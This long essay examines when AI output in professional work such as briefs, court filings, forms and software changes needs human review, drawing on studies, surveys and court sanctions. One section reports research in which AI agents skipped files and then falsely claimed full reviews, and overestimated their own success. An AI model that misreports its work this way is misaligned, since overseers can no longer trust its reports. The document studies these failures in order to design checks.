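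They tested this on three small open models that solved maths problems and then judged their own answers. One score was the probability the model gave to "yes, this is correct". The other came from a program trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity during the judgment. With 5% of answers checked, the program caught more of the errors than the probability score did in all six combinations of model and problem set, by a median of 7 percentage points. In one combination it caught 9 points more, although the two scores had no clear difference in AUROC. But the program ranked answers worse when trained on one problem set and used on the other. Most customers can't use this method. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the only way to get a confidence estimate through standard interfaces to the leading models is to ask the model after it finishes.

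Whatever the score, the firm has to keep sampling the outputs it doesn't normally check, or it won't know how many faults they contain. If it checks 300 of them at random and finds no faults, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) advises taking extra samples from the kinds of cases where the score is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of work.

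### The Checking Problem

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much review a confidence signal saves in six financial services workflows: extracting fixed fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling a balance with a transaction log, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising a filing, and comparing several filings. For the first four, a script generated the documents from preset values, so the right answers were known. The summaries and comparisons used real US filings.

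Ahuja tested four models on each workflow in three setups. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also cited a source passage and stated its confidence for each element, such as a single extracted field. In the third, it also reread its output, checked it against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 configurations three times.

To pass his demonstration test, a configuration had to get everything right in one run on one case, which is roughly what a committee sees when it watches a pilot. The production test had four requirements:

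- at least 99% of elements right across all cases and repeats
- the same output every time for the same input
- at least 95% of cited passages really present in the source
- an AUROC of at least 0.70 for the stated confidence

Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration test and 32 passed the production test. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration test, 22 had problems with accuracy and 15 had uninformative confidence.

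Ahuja then calculated the share of elements a person would have to check, starting with the lowest-confidence ones, to keep the remaining errors within 1%.

| Setup | Elements right | Review burden, threshold set with hindsight | Review burden on new cases | Error limit held on new cases | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
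| The same, plus self-checking | 94.8% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

Choosing a threshold in hindsight makes a tool look better than it is, because the threshold is fitted to the errors in one batch. Suppose a firm finds from a pilot that checking every figure with a stated confidence below 84% would have been just enough. If the next batch contains a wrong figure with a confidence of 90%, it will go out unchecked. To avoid overrating the tool, Ahuja set each threshold on half the cases and measured the result on the other half.

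He concludes that hindsight understates the burden by a factor of about 2.7, but that ratio holds only for the plain setup. With citations and confidence, the burden on new cases was 1.2 times the hindsight figure. With self-checking, it was lower than the hindsight figure, probably because some of the thresholds let too many errors through.

Some of the drop from 100% to 49% may also come from work that hardly needed checking. Ahuja sets the plain setup at 100% because he reasons that a reviewer without a confidence signal has no basis for skipping anything. But every model extracted the fixed fields perfectly in every setup, so a firm that had audited enough extractions could reasonably check very few of those fields, with or without stated confidence.

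Ahuja also describes self-checking as the only setup that broke the error limit, but by his own counts it did so in four configurations out of 20, and citations and confidence alone did so in three. That difference could easily be chance. The clearer result is that self-checking more than doubled the time without a detectable gain in accuracy.

The study is small, with six workflows, four unnamed models and three repeats, and one practitioner set the pass marks by judgment. But it shows that a firm can measure its review burden cheaply before it buys a tool.

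### An agent's own account of its work

Stated confidence was a weak signal even where it helped. In Ahuja's study, its AUROC averaged about 0.64 but was only 0.52 on the summaries, barely better than chance.

Models also tend to be overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), all eight models generally overestimated how much of a task they had completed, even when they judged it afterwards.

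Selective review depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so overconfidence alone doesn't ruin it. An agent that always puts its chance of success 30 points too high still ranks its riskiest work first. Overconfidence does harm when a firm takes the scores at face value and, for example, skips review of all work scored above 90%. Kaddour and colleagues got the most realistic estimates by asking the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether it had succeeded.

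An agent's account of what it did can be wrong too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or checking a collection of proofs. All the files fitted within each model's working memory. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

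Even so, the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a full review, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and only 19.6% disclosed it. The agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and covered every file in 366, so even if all 366 complete runs included that claim, it was true less than half the time.

The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that covered every file missed 32% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%. When an agent admitted a gap, though, its users knew that something remained to be checked. Requiring the agents to delegate parts of the job to subagents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

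These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough reading, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are also a few months old. But a model's report that it completed a review is clearly poor evidence that it did.

A firm can check coverage without another model. A short program can compare the files the agent opened with the files it was supposed to review, and send the reviewer a list of the ones it missed. This check wouldn't prove the agent read the rest properly. In 18% of the runs that covered every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines.

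### An agent that orders the queue

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested selective review with professionals. Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Large companies get hundreds or thousands of reports of suspicious emails a week, most of them about harmless messages. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested.

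Each of the 167 security analysts sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. For the other two groups, the emails that the agent called malicious came first. One of these groups also saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, while the other didn't know an agent was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono reversed its verdict on two emails in each queue and attached a plausible false explanation to each.

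He calculated that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they read only the ones it flagged. About 83% of that gain came from leaving the unflagged emails unread, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations. He estimated the gain from the analysts' times and answers because they actually went through the whole queue. The estimate assumes that the agent is perfect and that 12% of reported emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious, the agent finds 80% of them and 80% of its flags are right, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

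When the agent called a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict were about as likely as the control group to clear the email. But when the agent called a malicious email safe, they missed it 46% of the time, against 17% for the control group.

Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent considers safe. Skipping them makes sense for speed, but it means the agent handles most of the queue autonomously. If 119 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious and the agent finds 80% of those, about 24 malicious emails would remain among the roughly 880 that nobody reads. A firm that wants to audit the unread emails should probably hide the agent's verdict from the auditor, because the analysts who worked without the verdict caught far more of the agent's misses.

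The outputs most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking outputs by review value, which is the risk of an error multiplied by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could repair it, divided by the effort of the review. In the paper's test, half of 720 answers were wrong and a reviewer could check 144. Ranking by risk alone gave the reviewer about 43 repairable errors to check, while ranking by review value gave about 102. But ranking by review value left more of the serious errors unchecked, because they were harder to repair. It also gave no weight to stopping a wrong answer that nobody could fix. An analyst who can hold a brief back might do better to rank by risk and impact alone.

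### AI checkers that look for particular errors

An analyst can use a risk score to decide which brief to read, but not to find what is wrong with it. A checker that pointed to the doubtful figure would be more useful.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a checker called OSVerify that separates proposing an error from confirming it. It first splits a mathematical proof into parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole. It then checks repeatedly whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof, and rejects the proof if it confirms at least one. On one set of research problems, the same model was much better at distinguishing real errors from false alarms when judging a specific suspected error (an AUROC of 0.90) than at distinguishing valid from invalid proofs when judging them whole (0.68).

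The aim was to save experts from reading bad proofs while losing at most 5% of the good ones. On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting among repeated judgments, and 57% fewer after extra training of the confirming step. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the evaluation, so results on new proofs would probably be somewhat worse. The voting method had the same advantage, so the comparison is fairer than the absolute figures. With stronger models, OSVerify also found mistakes in 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. Human experts confirmed these mistakes, none of which overturned a paper's main conclusion.

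A checker can do damage if the model automatically revises its work in response. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Jev, a specialised model that returns choices and probabilities instead of text, to check the work of six models editing spreadsheets. When Jev rejected a result, the editing model had to revise it.

| Model doing the work | No verification | Verified by Jev | Verified by the same model |
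|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.9% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 84.3% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.9% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89.3% | 84.6% | 87.1% |

Verification helped the weakest model and hurt the other five, whichever model did the verifying. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly left some cells blank. Jev rejected the result, and Sol then filled the cells with the word "Keep".

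Simple arithmetic may explain the pattern. Suppose a check gets half the wrong results fixed but spoils a tenth of the right ones. A model that succeeds 60% of the time gains 20 percentage points and loses 6. One that succeeds 88% of the time gains 6 and loses almost 9, because it has fewer errors to fix and more good work to spoil. If the check instead flags results for a person to review, a false alarm usually wastes a few minutes and leaves the work intact.

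In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated flags of this kind for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. Their staff can double-check cases before paying, but not every detail of every case. Some states already use statistical models to pick the riskiest cases. Chohlas-Wood compared this with an AI that would flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

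In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above 6%. Risk scores alone could bring 25 of them below it, AI flags alone 19, and the two together 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination could both reach the target, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much review time. Flags alone fell short in some states because an AI can't find a job that the applicant never mentioned, while staff searching a high-risk case might.

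No real AI checked any cases, so the factor of seven depends heavily on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags are right, that a reviewer needs five minutes for each, and that she corrects 80% of the real errors, which comes to about eight minutes per corrected error. A general check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting an error there. If one part in ten contains an error, each correction takes 200 minutes. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions under every alternative he tried, but only a trial on real case files could show whether an AI's flags are that accurate.

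### When a test or a source beats a second model

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini answer 133 questions that required looking up figures in documents and calculating with them. It got 20 right, and 28 when it also had to redo the calculation in code. Adding a verification step by either model on top of that raised the score only to 29.

When a fixed rule can settle a question, a deterministic test is usually better than a second model. This is a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input. It can check whether a column adds up, a required clause is present or an agent wrote to a forbidden folder. Using a second model for these checks would add cost and random variation. Models are more useful for questions that depend on context, such as whether a plan for moving a database includes a credible way to undo the move. Jarmak recommends dividing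 the checks this way, but says that nobody has independently measured whether it works best.

A test covers only what its author thought of. If the model that wrote a program also writes its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the program will pass.

Citations can make a reviewer's check much quicker, though they don't find the fault for her. In the running example, the stale debt figure does appear in the company's filing, so a program that checks only whether the cited passage exists would approve it. But if the citation takes the analyst straight to the table, she can see last year's date at the top of the column.

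A second model is least useful as a check when it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs of models, from a set of 15 open models, on the same claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. If two models each wrongly accept a quarter of false claims, both would accept about 6% of false claims if their errors were independent, but about 11% with a correlation of 0.25. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but didn't eliminate it.

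Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 graded agents' work, their mistakes overlapped by only 16–21%. In Song's experiment, 52% of findings overlapped when reviewers used the same model, compared with 37–46% when they used different models. A checker from another company therefore seems worth having for questions that no test can settle. If it agrees with the drafter, that is still weak evidence that the work is right, because both may have made the same mistake.

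In Ahuja's own study, one answer key put a client in the wrong regulatory category. Two models that had classified the client correctly lost marks, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. All of his automatic checks passed. He found the error only because the result looked implausible and he went back to the case.

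## When can a model be left to finish professional work alone?

A firm can stop reviewing one type of task and keep reviewing the others. It might let a model copy figures from expense forms into a database with nobody watching, while an analyst still checks every client brief. So it makes sense to ask about one type of task at a time. Leaving the model alone is reasonable when four conditions hold:

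- The firm has measured the model's error rate on that type of task, and it is below q0, the threshold from the checking model under which a check isn't worth the time.
- The firm, and anyone else affected, could bear the worst fault the model might make.
- Somebody or something would detect a fault soon enough to reverse it.
- A named person answers for the result and has the time and authority to stop the model.

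### Why the average loss is a poor guide

The threshold q0 compares averages, but models with the same average loss can carry very different risks. Suppose one model puts a fault in one brief out of 100, and each fault takes ten hours to sort out. Another puts a fault in one brief out of 100,000, but each fault loses the firm 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Both models lose the firm an average of six minutes per brief.

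If the firm sends out 5,000 briefs a year, the first model causes about 50 faults and 500 hours of trouble, which the firm can budget for. The second model causes no trouble in 95% of years, but in the other 5% the firm may have to close. A manager who estimated the second model's losses from past records would probably put them at zero.

The firm has to limit the damage such a fault can do, for example by capping the payments an agent can make, withholding permission to delete records, or holding outgoing email for an hour, because auditing can't show that the fault is rare enough. To be confident that it occurs in fewer than one brief in 100,000, the firm would have to check about 300,000 briefs, as many as it handles in 60 years, and find no instance of it.

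The worst fault may also affect many tasks. If a data provider swaps two columns, the model could get all 100 of that week's briefs wrong in the same way. The firm should therefore consider the harm from a whole week of wrong briefs, as well as from a single one.

### How many clean audits are enough

Suppose the firm draws k drafts at random, audits each one fully and finds no faults. If the true error rate is q, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − q)^k. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q0, the firm needs a run long enough that a model erring at exactly q0 would pass at most 5% of the time:

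(1 − q0)^k ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q0), or about 3/q0.

The shortcut works because ln 20 is very close to 3 and −ln(1 − q0) is close to q0 when q0 is small. In Lijo's example, q0 is 0.85%, so the firm needs 352 clean drafts. The table is based on the same search and repair times as before and an assumed 24 minutes for a full audit of a twelve-figure brief.

| Loss from an escaped fault | Threshold error rate | Clean audits needed | Auditing time |
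|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 29 | 12 hours |
| 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 | 141 hours |
| about 83 hours | 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,198 hours |
| about 830 hours | 0.01% | 29,956 | 11,982 hours |

The number of audits needed grows roughly in proportion to the stakes. A small firm cannot do enough of them to justify unchecked use for high-stakes work, however good the model is.

A model's error rate must be well below the threshold for it to have a good chance of passing. A model that errs in 0.2% of drafts, less than a quarter of the 0.85% threshold, has only a 49% chance of getting through 352 audits without a fault. The calculation assumes that the auditor catches every faulty draft. If she misses three in ten, the firm needs about 500 clean audits to support the same claim.

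A firm that already reviews every brief can collect this evidence by recording what its reviewers find. But a review that stops after a few minutes doesn't count as a full audit. A benchmark score doesn't count either, because the 352 drafts have to come from the firm's own tasks.

### What undoes the evidence

If the auditor finds one fault in the 352 drafts, the firm can no longer make the claim. It could extend the audit to 558 drafts, since one fault in 558 supports the same conclusion as none in 352. But if it plans from the start to allow this extension, it will wrongly pass a model right at the threshold nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. If it keeps auditing until the results support the claim, the 95% confidence level means very little.

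A misspelt name and a payment to the wrong account each count as one failed draft, but the payment may show that the system can make more serious errors than the firm assumed. If the firm rewrites its instructions to prevent a fault from recurring, it has changed the system it was testing and should restart the count.

A new model version also restarts the count, because the newer model may be better on average and still fail on this task. The old audits remain useful because they give the firm 352 tasks with known answers. If the task is to extract fields, a program can compare the new version's output with those answers in minutes. The firm would still need some new tasks, in case the work has changed since the audits.

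Companies replace models often enough for it to be a real burden. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of their companies had replaced the model in a working application. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% said it took almost no effort. Even if the firm audited every brief, 352 full audits would take another three and a half weeks at 100 briefs a week.

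The error rate can rise without any change to the model if the mix of work changes. Suppose 95% of the briefs cover ordinary companies, with an error rate of 0.3%, and 5% cover banks, with an error rate of 8%. The overall rate is 0.69%, which is under the threshold. If banks come to make up 20% of the work, the overall rate rises to 1.84%, more than twice the threshold. The firm would have done better to treat these as two types of task, letting the model work alone on ordinary companies and reviewing every brief on a bank.

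### Auditing after the model is on its own

A firm finds out that something has changed by continuing to audit. Suppose it audits a random tenth of its briefs before they go out. Each faulty brief then has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, so on average nine faulty briefs reach clients before the auditor sees one. This number doesn't depend on the error rate, but the time it takes does. The nine go out within about two weeks at an error rate of 5%, and within about 20 weeks at 0.5%. About one time in twenty, 28 or more will go out before the auditor sees one.

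So the firm can set its sample size by deciding how many faulty briefs it could accept having to correct afterwards. If it could accept only one or two, it needs to audit between a third and a half of the work, and might as well consider reviewing all of it.

When an audit finds a fault, a sensible response is to review every new brief until someone knows the cause, then go back over recent briefs that nobody read. Sometimes the fault won't mean that the error rate has risen. With ten audits a week and an acceptable error rate of 0.5%, the auditor will find a fault about every 20 weeks even if the rate stays the same.

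The sample of work chosen for inspection should be random, particularly when other people can gain from a mistake. If a company never looks at expense claims under €50, some employees will learn to claim €49. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) makes this point about fraud, security and litigation, and suggests inspecting partly at random while still giving riskier cases more attention.

Many organisations can't yet meet even the first condition. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals in an October survey used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output.

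### The same conditions in three kinds of work

The right arrangement depends on the error spread as well as the type of work. The table compares a model that makes rare, isolated faults with one whose output is nearly always right but occasionally very bad. The arrangements in the table are judgements based on the four conditions, and nobody has tested these arrangements against each other.

| Work | Rare, isolated faults | Occasional badly flawed outputs |
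|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a form | No routine review after clean audits, but automatic rules and a random sample of full audits | A quick look at three fields on every form, and a full check of any form with a fault |
| Drafting a court filing | A lawyer checks every citation, quotation and fact against its source | A lawyer checks a few sources first, discards the draft if any are invented, and checks the replacement in full |
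| Changing production software | Unreviewed release of low-stakes changes, with a sample read line by line | Release to a few users first, with automatic reversal, and human review of anything that can't be reversed |

Forms are the easiest case. In Ahuja's tests, every model extracted the fixed fields perfectly. The right answer is on the page, so an auditor can check any entry in seconds, and a firm with thousands of forms can collect 352 clean audits quickly. If the firm keeps the original forms, it can usually correct a wrong entry later. As with the briefs, checking a few fields will usually catch a form with many wrong entries but miss a single wrong entry.

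Whether a model can be left to finish the work alone depends on whether somebody acts on the data at once. A wrong digit in a drug dose may do harm before any audit, whereas one in a mailing list is a nuisance.

### Why a lawyer has to read the filing

A court filing fails at least two of the conditions. The worst fault can make the client lose the case, and a lawyer can't take back a false statement that a judge has already read. Audits also help little, because a lawyer who files 50 briefs a year would need about seven years to collect 352.

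The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must review depends on the tool and the task, but before submitting anything to a court, a lawyer must review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct errors of law and fact. The opinion is guidance, and each state's rules and courts determine the consequences for a lawyer who ignores it.

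Opinion 512 also lets lawyers review a tool's output less if they have experience with it. An article in the National Law Review calls this "precisely the wrong guidance", because models and their safeguards change, so a tool that was reliable last week may not be today. This objection is strong when the lawyer has only a general impression of the tool, but weaker when the lawyer has audited the same version on the same kind of work. It also matters less for brainstorming than for case law.

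In an extreme case in September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held the lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board over a brief that included testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that Aarons had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of his client's murder trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His client, who is serving a life sentence, had to continue the appeal with a new lawyer.

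A short check might have exposed output this badly flawed, since looking up a few of the witnesses in the transcript would have been enough. The fine was also much smaller than what was at stake, because most of the risk fell on the client.

Other courts have imposed harsher penalties. A New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction and then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The State of Oregon describes a case in which the parties admitted to invented citations, then less than 12 hours later filed another document containing more. They had relied partly on Google Scholar to check that document. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed the proceeding.

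Naming someone as responsible for the work isn't enough if that person has no chance to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities. The judge fined only two of them $3,000. The third, the local counsel, took responsibility for the brief's errors, but he had received it at the last minute and the errors still reached the court.

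### Which software changes can go out unreviewed

Production software is the live software that customers or staff already depend on. The third condition matters most here, because a company can often undo a bad change. It can release the change to 1% of users, watch for crashes and errors, and have a program restore the old version if these increase.

Testing changes and being able to restore the old version protects well against a change that breaks something obvious. It protects much less against an isolated fault, such as a rounding error that takes a cent off some invoices, which can pass every test and run for months. Restoring the old version also doesn't bring back deleted records or recall emails. A person should therefore review changes to billing, security and stored data under either error pattern, but changes to the wording of a help page can probably go out unread.

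Companies seem to have become more careful in 2026 about letting AI agents make production changes without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two VentureBeat surveys that asked whether organisations with autonomous agents let some production changes through on automatic checks alone. In July, 75% of respondents said they already did or were building towards it within a year. In August, 56% said so, with 32% already allowing it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% building towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

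A fall of 19 points in a month is suspiciously large. The two surveys drew on different groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, who chose to take part. About 118 of the 140 respondents in August worked at organisations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points. The August group also included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). But the figure fell among those decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share doesn't explain the whole fall. The surveys don't show why people became more cautious.

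In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI features before release said that in the past year at least one feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. This is the share of respondents who reported any failure, not the share of features that failed, so a single failure counts the same whether a company released three features or a thousand. It does show that features that pass internal tests still need to be monitored after release.

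### When the reviewers can't keep up

Human review also depends on whether reviewers have time for it. Bartolucci and Vivo use queueing theory to show how a tool that saves time on the average task can still make tasks wait longer.

In the main example, a task takes a person one hour on average by hand, with little variation. With AI, she spends half an hour reviewing a draft. In 15% of tasks, she misses an error that later requires rework, which takes about 2.3 hours on average. Using AI therefore reduces the average time to 0.85 hours, but the time varies much more from task to task. The variance divided by the square of the mean rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

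Variation matters because one long task delays everything behind it. If tasks arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, and each takes T hours of one reviewer's time, then

average wait = λ × (average of T²) / (2 × (1 − λ × average of T)).

Squaring T gives rare long tasks a lot of weight. The average of T² is 1.10 by hand and 1.63 with AI. The waits below, in minutes, follow from the formula.

| Tasks per hour | Wait by hand | Wait with AI | Wait plus work by hand | Wait plus work with AI |
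|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 20 | 74 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 42 | 93 | 93 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 84 | 137 | 135 |
| 0.9 | 297 | 187 | 357 | 238 |

Waits are longer with AI when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. Above that rate, the team is so close to its limit that saving nine minutes per task outweighs the extra variation.

The problem looks smaller once the work itself is included, because the AI route in this example never takes more than about a minute longer from start to finish. But the result is sensitive to how much time AI saves. If AI saved 5% of the average time instead of 15%, with the same relative variation, a task would take 115 minutes instead of 93 at a rate of 0.5 per hour. Faster drafting can therefore lengthen the whole workflow, mainly when the time saved is small and rework is occasionally very long.

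AI can also help an overloaded team keep up. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, a team working by hand falls further behind every day. With the numbers above, the team can keep up if it sends more than 61% of the tasks through the AI. This works only because review and rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. A company can't know whether that is true unless it tracks the rework. If customers or another department fix the errors, the AI route will look faster than it is.

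When other tasks are waiting, each minute spent reviewing one draft delays all of them, so a draft has to look riskier before it is worth reading. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, tasks arrive at the same rate but risky drafts become more common, and the reviewer's threshold rises from a 10.6% chance of an error to 32.9%. A draft with a 30% chance of being wrong then goes out without the review it would have had before.

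The analyst's threshold moves in the same way. If delays to other work mean that each minute she spends on a brief loses the firm three minutes, q0 rises from 0.85% to about 2.6%. She would then be right to check less, given the hours she has. Giving her fewer drafts or another colleague will help, but telling her to be more careful won't.

The model is theoretical, with invented values. It treats the reviewers as a single team, although in practice a few senior people are often the bottleneck. It also assumes that tasks arrive independently, but Bartolucci and Vivo expect deadlines and other bursts of work to lengthen the waits.

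### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI, covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, so it probably wouldn't apply to the financial briefs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the July 2026 amendments, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and that the oversight be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

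The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The article requires human checks on every output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

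Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Most systems already in use by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't obvious whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change, which matters to companies that do so every year.

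### Should a person review everything?

The first argument for requiring human review everywhere is that the person harmed by an error may have no say in how carefully the work is checked, as Aarons's client had no say in how carefully his lawyer checked the brief. A firm that saves money by skipping review also has an interest in believing that its model is reliable. Many firms can't measure the quality of the output, the model may change before they have finished measuring, and no realistic number of audits can rule out a very rare disaster. A rule that someone must always review the work is also simple to understand and enforce.

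The main weakness of mandatory human review is that reviewers can miss errors. The experts in EduPanel missed many of the planted errors, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults as faults get rarer. If the law requires a signature on every output, people will sign, and clients may trust the signature more than they should. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Warning reviewers about automation bias does little to help if they have too many drafts to check carefully in the time available.

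Reviewing everything a model produces also takes time away from the work that needs review most. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week and 20 court filings to check, which gives her two hours for each. If she must also spend a minute on each of 1,000 forms that the model almost never gets wrong, she has 70 minutes left for each filing.

It seems better to require human review unless the firm can show that the four conditions hold, and to require it always where a single fault could do severe, irreversible harm. The firm should also have to show that its reviewers catch faults, for example by planting some and measuring the share they find. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their bias towards trusting the machine, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many faults they catch.
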